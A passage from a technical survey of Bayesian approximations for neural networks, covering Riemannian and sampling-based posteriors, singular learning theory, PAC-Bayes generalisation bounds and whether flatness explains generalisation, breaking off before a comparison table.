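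The diffusion clearly beats both Laplace methods, but it only matches the trained network on the first two datasets and does worse on the third. On CIFAR-10, it also detects unfamiliar images no better than the trained network, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.878 when the unfamiliar images are house numbers. The diffusion takes no steps in the sloppy directions, so these results don't show that a posterior can safely explore them. Roy and colleagues also describe a walk along the surface of equal predictions, but they tried it only on toy problems.

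The diffusion also takes far more computation than ordinary Laplace, which computes its eigenvectors once and reuses them for every sample. The diffusion needs a new set at each step of each sample's walk, and for CIFAR-10 each set took 5,000 Lanczos iterations.

### Samples that follow the valley

Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, keep the variance in the sloppy directions and bend the path of each sample instead. They treat the regularised loss ℒ, which includes the weight decay penalty, as the height of a landscape, and they count climbing as part of the distance travelled. Each sample starts as an ordinary Laplace step v. They use v as the initial velocity of a path c(t) from the trained weights, and follow the path for one unit of time according to

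c″ = −∇ℒ · (c′ᵀ H c′) / (1 + ‖∇ℒ‖²)

where c′ and c″ are the velocity and acceleration, and H is the Hessian of ℒ. When the path starts to climb the side of a valley, where the loss curves upwards, the acceleration points back downhill. Evaluating the equation takes a gradient and one Hessian-vector product.

On a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs, sampled Laplace reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for linearised Laplace and 87.6% for the Riemannian method. The Riemannian method was also much less sensitive to the prior. When α was not tuned, its test loss stayed at about 0.29, while that of linearised Laplace rose from 0.325 to 0.403.

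The path has the same length as the original step, so any error in the scale of the Gaussian carries over to the path. Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when the Hessian is extremely degenerate, because the initial velocities become huge. With MacKay's choice of α, a large network's steps can be many times as long as its weight vector. Networks with more weights also need more solver steps, and Bergamin and colleagues' image classifiers were small networks trained on 5,000 images.

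Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, use a simpler procedure, which needs no curvature:

1. Make several copies of the trained weights, and give each copy its own random direction.
2. Move each copy a short distance in its direction.
3. Take a few gradient steps on the training loss to return it to a good fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping the weights after each round.

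In a large network, a random direction lies almost entirely in the sloppy subspace, so step 2 mostly explores sloppy directions and step 3 corrects for the bends. In the two-weight network, for example, moving from (1, 1) to (1.71, 0.29) lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.5. Gradient descent in very small steps, without weight decay, then leads to (1.77, 0.56), where the prediction is 1 again.

Reichlin and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the collected weights and reconstructs them, to produce more samples with little computation. They interpolate between the compressed trained weights and the compressed endpoint of each path, then reconstruct a full weight vector from the result.

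The next table gives test losses from the two papers, which used different networks and training procedures.

| Method | MNIST, Bergamin | MNIST, Reichlin | FashionMNIST, Bergamin | FashionMNIST, Reichlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.167 | – | 0.541 | – |
| Sampled Laplace | 0.871 | 2.42 | 1.026 | 2.24 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.204 | 0.96 | 0.549 | 1.27 |
| Riemannian Laplace | 0.115 | 1.11 | 0.472 | 1.20 |
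| Perturb and refine | – | 0.12 | – | 0.58 |
| Ensemble | – | 0.17 | – | 0.47 |

The Riemannian method did almost ten times worse on MNIST when Reichlin and colleagues ran it. They attribute such differences to Laplace methods being sensitive to network size and to the quality of the trained weights. Whatever the reason, their comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would rank if both were well tuned. It also leaves out the trained network on its own, so it doesn't show whether sampling improved the predictions. On CIFAR-10, where they sampled only the last two layers, their method had a loss of 0.70, compared with 0.84 for the Riemannian one.

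Perturbing and refining finds good networks, but it doesn't draw them from a Bayesian posterior. The length of the drift, the number of rounds and the number of gradient steps determine how far the samples spread. Reichlin and colleagues then give every point along a compressed path the same probability. The method therefore replaces the choice of α with several others.

### The objection from singular learning theory

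Bending the samples leaves open how much posterior probability lies in each part of the valley. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers models in which different weights can give the same predictions or the Fisher matrix can have zero eigenvalues. According to the theory, the main problem with the Laplace approximation is that it omits the higher-order terms in the loss, which determine the volume of the low-loss region when the curvature matrix is degenerate.

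Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the theory to the surroundings of a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose expected loss on a new example is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^κ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c and positive integer m. The exponent κ is the local learning coefficient. (Lau and colleagues write it as λ, but κ avoids confusion with the eigenvalues.) With m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε takes κ more bits to specify the weights. If all P eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, κ is P/2. A smaller κ means that the volume shrinks more slowly.

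Two models with one weight each have mean losses w² and w⁴. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) in the first model, so κ = ½, and between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) in the second, so κ = ¼. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10.

With 10,000 examples and α = 1, the first model's posterior standard deviation is 0.007, and the Laplace approximation gives the correct value. The second model's true posterior standard deviation is about 0.058, but the curvature at w = 0 is zero, so the Laplace approximation gives the prior's value of 1, which is 17 times too large. The error grows with more data because the true posterior keeps narrowing while the Laplace approximation stays the same width.

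The Laplace approximation also gets the marginal likelihood wrong when the loss grows as w⁴ along a direction. For large N, the negative log marginal likelihood near a minimum is approximately the summed training loss plus κ log N. The Laplace formula adds ½ log N for each positive eigenvalue and nothing for each zero eigenvalue, but a w⁴ direction should add ¼ log N. The count is therefore wrong whether we treat the direction as determined or undetermined, and any α chosen using it is wrong too.

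Counting nonzero eigenvalues can still give the right exponent when the Hessian is degenerate. It does for the two-weight network, even though the Gaussian has the wrong shape: κ is ½, half the rank of the GGN, because the loss rises quadratically away from the curve w1·w2 = 1. Along the straight sloppy direction the loss is 12.5t⁴, which would suggest adding ¼ to κ, but the loss rises there only because the curve bends away from the line.

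The count would also fail if the label were 0 instead of 1. The loss would then be 50(w1·w2)², and the low-loss region around (0, 0) would be a cross along the two axes. All the eigenvalues at (0, 0) would be zero, but κ would still be ½.

In general, a Hessian of rank r limits κ to the range

r/2 ≤ κ ≤ (P + r)/4

Each direction with positive curvature contributes ½ to κ. The other directions contribute between 0 and ¼ each on average, because a loss without a quadratic term at its minimum can rise no faster than a fourth power. For a network with 270,000 weights and a Hessian of rank 2,000, κ could lie between 1,000 and 68,000, and the eigenvalues alone cannot narrow that range.

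Trained networks often have tiny eigenvalues rather than exact zeros, and κ can then be misleading too, because it describes the limit of very small ε. For example, the mean loss 10⁻⁶w² + w⁴ has a learning coefficient of ½, like any quadratic minimum, but the quadratic term dominates only when w is between −0.001 and 0.001. With 10,000 examples, the posterior is still about 0.058 wide, and the Laplace approximation still gives almost 1. The posterior's width depends more on the shape of the loss at that scale than on the curvature or the limiting exponent.

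### Sampling near the trained weights

Sampling the posterior without assuming any shape for the loss avoids both problems. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, adds noise to gradient descent. Lau and colleagues use a version that pulls the weights back towards w*:

w_new = w − (η/2)[β∇L(w) + g(w − w*)] + √η · z

Here η is the step size, β scales the loss, g sets the strength of the pull toward w*, and z is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient is an estimate from a small batch of examples. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the weights should visit each point near w* with probability proportional to exp(−βL(w) − (g/2)‖w − w*‖²).

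According to *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a blog post about toy models with one or two weights, the noise from random batches in ordinary training is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum, so it vanishes along degenerate directions and cannot move the weights along them. In one example, the posterior concentrated on the most degenerate point as the amount of data grew, while stochastic gradient descent stayed stuck on a less degenerate line.

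Lau and colleagues estimate κ from the sampled weights as

κ ≈ β · [average L(w) − L(w*)], with β = 1/log N

When the pull is weak, a direction contributes ½ to this estimate if its loss is quadratic and ¼ if its loss is fourth-power, however steep the loss is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes κ as a measure of a network's effective complexity that can distinguish models with similar training losses.

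No one has proved that the sampler works for such losses. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the usual guarantees require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly. The loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the guarantees don't apply to networks with two or more layers.

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five samplers on linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, for which Aoyagi (2024) derived exact learning coefficients. Each sampler gave nearly unbiased estimates at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the most accurate results. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its estimates become absurdly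 large when the step size is too high, which makes the error easy to notice.

A sampler with a correct κ reproduces one property of the local posterior but could still predict poorly. In Reichlin and colleagues' comparison, plain SGLD had a test loss of 1.60 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its loss was 0.78, second only to their own method. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that linear networks may lack some of the degeneracies that nonlinear ones have.

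### Testing the quadratic description

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how far a network's weights can move in a random direction before the average KL divergence from the original predictions reaches a cutoff. They used many such distances to estimate the volume of the region where the divergence stays below the cutoff. If the divergence is quadratic in the distance moved, this volume grows as the cutoff to the power P/2, where P is the number of weights.

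Scherlis and Belrose found this exponent in Pythia 31M, a small language model, and in an image classifier with 3.4 million weights for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Published learning coefficients are lower than P/2. They think the difference arises because they measured divergence instead of training loss, or because they used a Gaussian prior that limits the volume along flat directions.

The result is weak evidence that the loss is quadratic along sloppy directions. A random direction includes a little of every eigenvector, so the distance depends on the average curvature, which the stiff directions dominate. The exponent could be P/2 even if the loss along the sloppy directions grew as the fourth power of distance. Straight lines also miss any part of the low-loss region that can only be reached along a curved path.

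Another of Scherlis and Belrose's experiments is evidence against the quadratic description. For a network with 4,810 weights, they used the Hessian of the divergence to favour flatter directions. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid, the right weighting would give its exact volume from a single direction. But weighting by the full Hessian hardly improved on using unweighted directions, while weighting by its diagonal alone did much better. They suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may not quite be the longest directions of the region, but they cannot explain why the diagonal works so well.

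A more direct test is to draw weights from the Laplace posterior, run the real network on the training data and measure the average rise in the summed loss. If the quadratic description holds over the length of the samples, the rise should be close to

½ Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + α)

which is half the effective dimensionality. For the two-weight network, the predicted rise is 0.50 and the actual rise is 38. The test needs only forward passes, and repeating it with the noise confined to one group of eigenvectors at a time would show where in the spectrum the description fails.

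Local sampling allows a second test. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate of κ should equal half the effective dimensionality with α replaced by g/β. The two-weight network would pass because the sampler can follow the curve of exact fits, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of that curve. If a network fails the first test but passes the second, it needs linearised prediction or curved samples, but its eigenvalues can still be used to count the directions that the data determine. If it fails both, its eigenvalues cannot be relied on to estimate the posterior's volume either.

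## Whether sloppy directions give useful generalisation bounds

If a network fits its training data over a large region of weight space, its weights need little precision. PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct) theory uses this to bound the error rate on new examples. The bound applies to a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from a distribution Q for every prediction, and depends on the error rate on the training examples and the divergence of Q from a prior. Each direction in which Q must be narrower than the prior loosens the bound, so a network with many sloppy directions should get a tighter one.

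### The cost of narrowing a direction

Let ê(Q) be the average error rate on the training set for weights drawn from Q, and let e(Q) be the same average for new examples from the same source. David McAllester proved the basic bound in 1999. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, use it in this form:

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √[(D + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1))]

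Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training set, the bound holds for every Q at once, so Q may depend on the training data. The prior must not depend on that data. A bound above 1 is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean w₀ and variance 1/α in every direction. Let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*, with variance s_i along curvature eigenvector i. The prior looks the same whichever perpendicular axes we choose, so the divergence splits into a distance term and one term per eigenvector:

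D = (α/2)‖w* − w₀‖² + ½ Σ_i [αs_i − 1 − ln(αs_i)]

A direction left at the prior variance 1/α adds nothing to the sum. A direction narrowed to the Laplace variance 1/(λ_i + α) adds

½[ln((λ_i + α)/α) + α/(λ_i + α) − 1]

The benefit of narrowing is a better fit. In the quadratic approximation, a variance of s_i raises the expected summed loss by ½λ_i s_i. Adding this to the direction's share of D and setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

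λ_i + α − 1/s_i = 0

so the best variance is 1/(λ_i + α). The Laplace posterior is therefore the best trade between divergence and expected loss when a unit of each counts equally.

At this optimum, the loss and the divergence for one direction add up to ½ ln(1 + λ_i/α), which also appears in the log marginal likelihood. If the direction keeps the prior variance, the sum is ½λ_i/α, all from the loss. For a direction with λ_i = α/10, which a low-rank posterior might discard, the two sums are 0.048 and 0.050, but for λ_i = 10α they are 1.2 and 5.

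The square root slightly changes the trade-off between divergence and loss. If the square-root term has value g, one more unit of divergence raises the bound by about 1/(4gN), while one more unit of summed loss raises the mean loss by 1/N. If the error rate rises by the same amount as the mean loss, the best variance is 1/(4gλ_i + α), which equals the Laplace variance when g is ¼.

For a worked example, take 60,000 training examples and a network with 800,000 weights. Suppose that 2,500 directions have λ_i = 99α and the rest have no curvature. Narrowing one stiff direction a hundredfold adds ½(4.61 + 0.01 − 1), or about 1.81, to the divergence. All 2,500 add about 4,520. Ignoring the distance and logarithmic terms, the bound rises by

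√(4,520 / 120,000) ≈ 0.19

A posterior with one shared variance would have to be a hundred times narrower in all 800,000 directions to reach the same expected loss. Its divergence would be about 1.45 million, which adds about 3.5 to the bound and makes it vacuous.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger later proved a tighter version, which limits e(Q) through the inequality

ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (D + ln(N/δ)) / (N − 1)

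If the sampled networks misclassify 3% of the training examples, a divergence of 4,520 gives a bound of about 0.145, compared with 0.22 from the square-root version. When the training error is almost zero, the bound is close to D/N, and some authors use this simpler expression. But adding D/N to a training error of 3% would give 0.105, which is lower than the bound the theorem gives.

Miani's thesis derives a bound for the Laplace posterior directly from the GGN eigenvalues. Zero eigenvalues contribute nothing, so the bound need not grow with the number of weights. It requires a loss between 0 and 1, which excludes ordinary cross-entropy.

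### Optimising the bound on handwritten digits

The first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images. Their procedure then had four steps:

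1. Centre the prior on the random weights from which training started.
2. Centre Q on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust the mean of Q, its variances and the prior variance, so as to minimise an upper bound on the error.
4. Draw 150,000 networks from the final Q to estimate its training error, and compute the bound from the Langford–Seeger inequality.

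The prior cannot depend on the training data, so adjusting its variance to fit that data would normally invalidate the bound. Dziugaite and Roy choose the variance from a fixed list of values and make the bound hold for all of them together. At their starting value, covering the whole list adds only about 12 to the divergence.

Six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights had error bounds between 0.161 and 0.223. Test error was about 0.03 for the sampled networks and 0.013 to 0.018 for the original trained networks. The divergences ranged from 5,144 to 8,558. Even if the distance term were zero, a divergence of 5,144 would allow the variance to shrink a hundredfold in only about 2,800 directions, so Q must have stayed close to the prior in most of that network's 471,000 directions.

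Dziugaite and Roy also trained one network on random labels. Its divergence was 201,131, or 39 times that of the same architecture with true labels, and its bound was vacuous. The bound should be vacuous here, since nothing learned from random labels can carry over to new examples. But they point out that a perfect optimiser would not have kept fitting the random labels. Moving Q back to the prior would have brought the divergence close to zero and the error to about 50%.

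### Aligning the covariance with the curvature

A diagonal covariance can also loosen the bound, because it misses correlations between weights. In the two-weight network at (1, 1) with α = 1, the loss and divergence for the eigenbasis posterior total ½ ln 201, or 2.65, ignoring the distance term. The best diagonal posterior narrows both weights, and its total is 4.62. Dziugaite and Roy suggested that modelling groups of strongly dependent weights might tighten their bounds.

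Wu and colleagues tried this using the layer-by-layer Kronecker approximation. They kept the same kind of prior but gave Q a separate variance along each approximate eigenvector instead of for each weight. The optimised variances were smaller along the eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, as the derivation predicts. The table shows the resulting bounds for the two-class problem.

| Hidden layers | Test error | Bound, one variance per weight | Bound, one variance per eigenvector |
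|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 0.015 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 0.016 | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| 2 of 300 units | 0.015 | 0.169 | 0.125 |
| 2 of 600 units | 0.015 | 0.192 | 0.146 |
| 10 of 600 units | 0.018 | 0.287 | 0.213 |
| 10 of 200 units | 0.021 | 0.417 | 0.215 |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 0.493 | 0.605 | 0.568 |

The eigenbasis improved every bound and nearly halved the one for the network with ten layers of 200 units. The best bound is still eight times the test error. The bounds for random labels are below 1 but useless, because guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.5.

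### When the shape of the covariance matters

These bounds combine several ingredients, so a good result does not show that the variances deserve the credit. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, separated them. He trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with its original ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. He kept the mean of Q at the trained weights, because moving it would measure the flatness of a different point. He then compared three combinations:

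- A prior centred at zero, and a Q with the same variance as the prior in every direction.
- A prior centred at the random initial weights, and the same kind of Q.
- A prior centred at the initial weights, and a Q with an optimised variance for each weight.

Moving the centre of the prior made the vacuous bounds on MNIST non-vacuous, and optimising the separate variances then barely improved them. All the bounds on CIFAR-10 were vacuous.

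The centre of the prior matters so much because of the distance term. Dziugaite and Roy drew their initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at twice that value. For the network with 600 hidden units, the squared length of the initial weight vector is therefore about 590. A prior centred at zero with variance e⁻⁶, the value from which their optimisation started, would add about 120,000 to the divergence for the initial weights alone, which is enough to make the bound vacuous.

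A nearby centre also makes the shape of the covariance less important. If w* is close to w₀, we can choose a large α without making the distance term too big. The prior is then narrow, so Q can share the prior's variance in every direction without much damage to the fit. A shared variance failed in the worked example because α was fixed at a value that required Q to be a hundred times narrower than the prior in the stiff directions.

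Part of Pitas's negative result came from imperfect optimisation. For a fixed prior variance, he derived the best covariance directly from the curvature. It has the Laplace form, and its diagonal version improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10% over the numerically optimised variances. Letting the prior variances adapt to the curvature as well gave another 5–10%, but the bound is then invalid because the prior depends on the training data. Pitas used this invalid version to estimate the most that a diagonal covariance could achieve.

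The result does not carry over automatically to a covariance in the eigenbasis. For a quadratic loss and a fixed α, the lowest possible sum of loss and divergence, apart from the distance term, is

- (P/2) ln(1 + λ̄/α) with one shared variance, where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue.
- ½ Σ_j ln(1 + h_j/α) with one variance per weight, where h_j is a diagonal entry of the curvature matrix.
- ½ Σ_i ln(1 + λ_i/α) with one variance per eigenvector.

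Each posterior in this list does at least as well as the one before it. In the two-weight network, both diagonal entries equal the average eigenvalue of 100, so giving each weight its own variance doesn't help. Using the eigenbasis still reduces the value from 4.62 to 2.65. The same could happen in a large network if every stiff direction is spread evenly over the weights. But when α is much larger than the curvature, all three expressions are close to ½ Σ_i λ_i/α. With α = 1,000, the two-weight values are 0.095 for the shared and per-weight variances and 0.091 for the eigenbasis.

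The experiments suggest that the eigenbasis helps. Wu and colleagues chose their prior as Dziugaite and Roy did, so the centring cannot explain the difference between their two columns of bounds. Pitas also tried a covariance that allowed correlations among the weights entering each unit. At low to medium training error, it improved on even the invalid diagonal bounds by 8.2%, 7.5% and 4.4% for ten, five and two classes.

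Neither test isolates the effect of the full eigenbasis at the trained weights. Pitas left out correlations between units, and the procedure that Wu and colleagues adapted also moves the mean. Most of Pitas's bounds used 1,000 sampled networks, for which the general theorem requires an allowance of about 0.06 for sampling error. He considers this a technicality because his estimates converged much faster than the theorem assumes.

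### A bound from the spectrum

Yang and colleagues used the sloppiness of the Hessian to calculate a generalisation bound without numerical optimisation. The bound was 0.32 for a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 600 units. In 2022 they described it as the only analytical non-vacuous bound for deep networks.

They measure effective dimensionality by counting the eigenvalues of the mean loss's Hessian whose absolute value is at least α/(2(N − 1)). On the scale of the summed loss, this threshold corresponds to λ_i of about α/2. The count was 2,429 of about 800,000 directions, or 0.3%.

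Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, reproduce the formula for a version of the bound without the square root. In the notation used here, and with N − 1 replaced by N, it is

e(Q) ≤ [Σ_{i≤r} ln(1 + 2λ_i/α) + 2/c + α‖w* − w₀‖²] / (4N)

where r is the effective dimensionality and c is the rate at which the eigenvalues decay exponentially beyond it. (Chen and colleagues print the logarithm without the division by α. This must be a slip, because the bound would then change with the units of the weights.)

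The bound depends on the shape of the long tail through the term 2/c. If the spectrum has 500 eigenvalues in every factor of ten, c is about 0.0046, and with 60,000 examples the tail adds only 0.002 to the bound. The earlier power law, λ_i = 10⁵/i with α = 10 and ten million weights, is far from exponential. Summing ln(1 + 2λ_i/α) over its tail gives about 117,000, which adds 0.49 to the bound. Counting the directions above a threshold is therefore not enough to establish a good bound.

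The formula also takes the expected loss from the quadratic approximation instead of measuring training error, so the result is only as reliable as that approximation at the distances typical samples reach. Pitas plotted the loss along four random directions and found it nearly quadratic at those distances. But the stiff directions dominate such plots, as they do in Scherlis and Belrose's experiments. Dziugaite and Roy's bound avoids this problem by sampling networks and counting their errors. If curvature only guides the choice of Q, a failure of the quadratic approximation makes the bound looser but still valid.

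In *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023) derive a bound that also depends on the whole spectrum, for regression models that fit their training data exactly. The bound includes the log determinant of JJᵀ, where J is the stacked training Jacobian. This is the sum of the logarithms of all the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, so small eigenvalues lower the bound and large ones raise it. They suggest that ignoring the rest of the spectrum may be one reason measures based on the top Hessian eigenvalues sometimes predict test performance poorly. Their result is asymptotic, so it does not give a strict guarantee for a particular finite dataset.

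### Whether sloppy data explain good generalisation

Yang and colleagues report that networks trained on non-sloppy inputs lack a sloppy Hessian and Fisher matrix, and generalise poorly. They also found that training happens mostly in the non-sloppy directions, and used this to design priors that gave more accurate bounds after numerical optimisation. Mao and colleagues add that sloppy models in biology often predict well even under new conditions, such as drug regimens unlike those used to fit them.

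Chen and colleagues varied the sloppiness directly. They drew inputs from Gaussians whose covariance eigenvalues decayed exponentially, and labelled them with a fixed random network. They trained the same architecture, with 78,902 weights, on each dataset. As the decay rate rose from 0.1 to 20, test accuracy rose from 93.7% to 98.8%.

This supports the link between sloppy inputs and good generalisation, but it does not show that sloppy weight directions cause it. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the labelling rule is also easier to learn when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions. Sloppy inputs are not sufficient either, because Dziugaite and Roy's random-label network was trained on the same images as the others, yet had a far larger divergence and learned nothing that applied to new images.

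To measure how many degrees of freedom the data constrain, Chen and colleagues use a quantity that they call learning capacity:

C = −N² dU/dN

where U is the average test loss of networks trained on N examples. If the test loss falls as a constant plus κ/N, where κ is the local learning coefficient, then C = κ, so each direction with positive curvature again counts as ½.

They estimated U at about 15 dataset sizes, training 100 networks at each, and calculated the slope from a smooth curve. In the experiment with artificial inputs, the capacity fell from about 1,117 for the slowest decay to 70 for the fastest. For networks trained on real data, it was always a small fraction of the number of weights:

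| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| All-convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide residual | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

Chen and colleagues compared the capacity with the PAC-Bayes effective dimensionality in two networks and found that they were of the same order in both. Across dataset sizes, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2 for LeNet, a value that could easily arise by chance.

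The agreement is useful because one measure comes from curvature and the other from learning curves. But the learning capacity is calculated from losses on held-out data, so it cannot replace a bound that uses only the training set. Its rank correlation with test loss across different architectures was also modest, at 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on WikiText-2, a text dataset.

### What the guarantees leave out

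All the bounds on Q concern the average error of randomly drawn networks, whereas people normally use the single trained network. Dziugaite and Roy's trained networks made fewer errors than the sampled ones, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the trained network. In a two-class problem, the bounds do extend to a majority vote of the sampled networks. The vote is wrong only when at least half of them are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average. Wu and colleagues' best bound of 0.120 therefore becomes 0.240 for the vote.

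Non-vacuous bounds have also been difficult to obtain for larger datasets. Pitas describes 2018 work by Zhou and colleagues, who obtained loose but non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet by first compressing the networks. These bounds apply to the compressed networks, whose weights may differ greatly from the original weights.

A test set is much more informative than a PAC-Bayes bound about how well a classifier works. With 10,000 held-out images, Dziugaite and Roy could bound their trained networks' error at about 0.005 above the measured rate. A PAC-Bayes bound is useful mainly for showing that a particular property of the network, such as a large region of good weights, is enough to imply some generalisation.

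### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tightened the bounds without relying on better curvature estimates. Some rescalings of a ReLU network's weights change the divergence but leave the network's function unchanged. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) search for the one with the smallest divergence, using an algorithm that provably finds it when the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero.

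They tested it on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The divergence typically fell to a quarter of its original value and the bound to half, as expected when the bound scales with the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. The gain is comparable to the largest improvement that Wu and colleagues obtained from the eigenbasis, and the two methods could in principle be combined.

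García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, work on the inequality itself, deriving tighter explicit formulas for the error rate and methods for including the bound in the training objective. They claim the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. That claim needs some qualification, because Rouchouse and colleagues reported non-vacuous bounds on the same dataset in the same month, and Zhou and colleagues had already obtained them for the larger ImageNet.

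Other researchers are moving away from distributions over weights. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports classical weight-space bounds of 148% for an image classifier with 101,770 weights and 947% for one with 4.2 million. Its own bounds, based on distributions over the data, are 10.3% and 8.8%, compared with test errors of 2.6% and 0.8%. The results table lists the same weight noise, 0.048, for all the networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a posterior that is narrow only in the stiff directions would perform.

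*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) instead derives bounds from the quality of a network's internal representations. It cites 2025 work by Than and Phan on non-vacuous bounds for unmodified trained networks. Such bounds would remove the need to add noise to the weights.

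## Whether flatness causes good generalisation

Even a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound does not show that flatness is the reason real networks generalise. Researchers often run three different claims together:

- Among networks that fit the same data, flatter ones make fewer test errors.
- Networks with fewer stiff directions make fewer test errors.
- Sloppiness is the reason that networks with more weights than examples generalise at all.

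The largest eigenvalue and the effective dimensionality can rank networks differently. Suppose that α = 10 and that one network has 10 eigenvalues of 100,000, while another has 10,000 eigenvalues of 100, with all other eigenvalues zero. Both networks have the same trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), which is a common measure of sharpness. The first is a thousand times sharper by its largest eigenvalue, but its effective dimensionality is about 10, compared with about 9,091 for the second.

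### The description-length argument

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima correspond to simple networks. In a wide region of low loss, the weights need only a few digits of precision, so a short message can describe the network. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits. If b is small compared with the number of examples, probably none of them will fit the training data by luck.

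Curvature determines the length of the message, because the weights need to be specified only to within about 1/√λ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. With a prior of width 1/√α, this takes about ½ log₂(1 + λ/α) bits per eigenvector, the same term as in the log marginal likelihood. The first network above needs 66 bits and the second about 17,300. The argument therefore gives more support to counting stiff directions than to looking at the largest eigenvalue.

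According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also thought that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight. The calculation above doesn't require this, because it gives each eigenvector its own precision.

The third claim also depends on how training selects minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes the usual explanation, that gradient descent tends to find minima with a large volume. A region that is twice as wide in 1,000 directions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume, so even a weak bias towards volume would matter. The paper objects that this explanation ignores dataset size. Fewer examples constrain fewer directions, so they leave the summed loss flatter, yet networks trained on fewer examples generalise worse.

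A theorem about linear regression suggests how to take the dataset into account. Maddox and colleagues restate a 2018 result by Dobriban and Wager for a model whose true weights come from the prior and whose labels have noise variance 1. The expected squared error on new labels is

1 + γ/N

where γ is the effective dimensionality. (This version covers new labels at the training inputs.) So the number of stiff directions matters relative to the number of examples. Under the earlier power law, ten times as much data raises γ from about 69,100 to 461,500, and the excess error γ/N falls by only a third. With 500 eigenvalues in every factor of ten, γ rises from 2,000 to 2,500 and the excess error falls by seven eighths.

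### Effective dimensionality across widths and depths

Maddox and colleagues tested whether the count also works for neural networks. They began with double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls as a network grows, rises near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100. Among the networks wide enough to reach near-zero training loss, effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as width increased, even though effective dimensionality was computed from the training data alone.

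The proposed explanation is that a network that can barely fit the data needs precisely tuned weights. Larger networks can fit the same data in more ways, including flatter solutions that training can find more easily. The same pattern appeared in a linear model with 200 data points, 20 informative features and a growing number of pure noise features.

They also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had high effective dimensionality and high test loss. Both were lower in deeper networks.

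The table compares how effective dimensionality and other measures correlate with test loss across networks with a training loss below 0.1. PAC-Bayes sharpness is 1/σ², where σ is the largest level of weight noise that raises the average training error by no more than 0.1. The magnitude-aware version scales the noise to the size of each weight. The path-norm is the square root of the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1.

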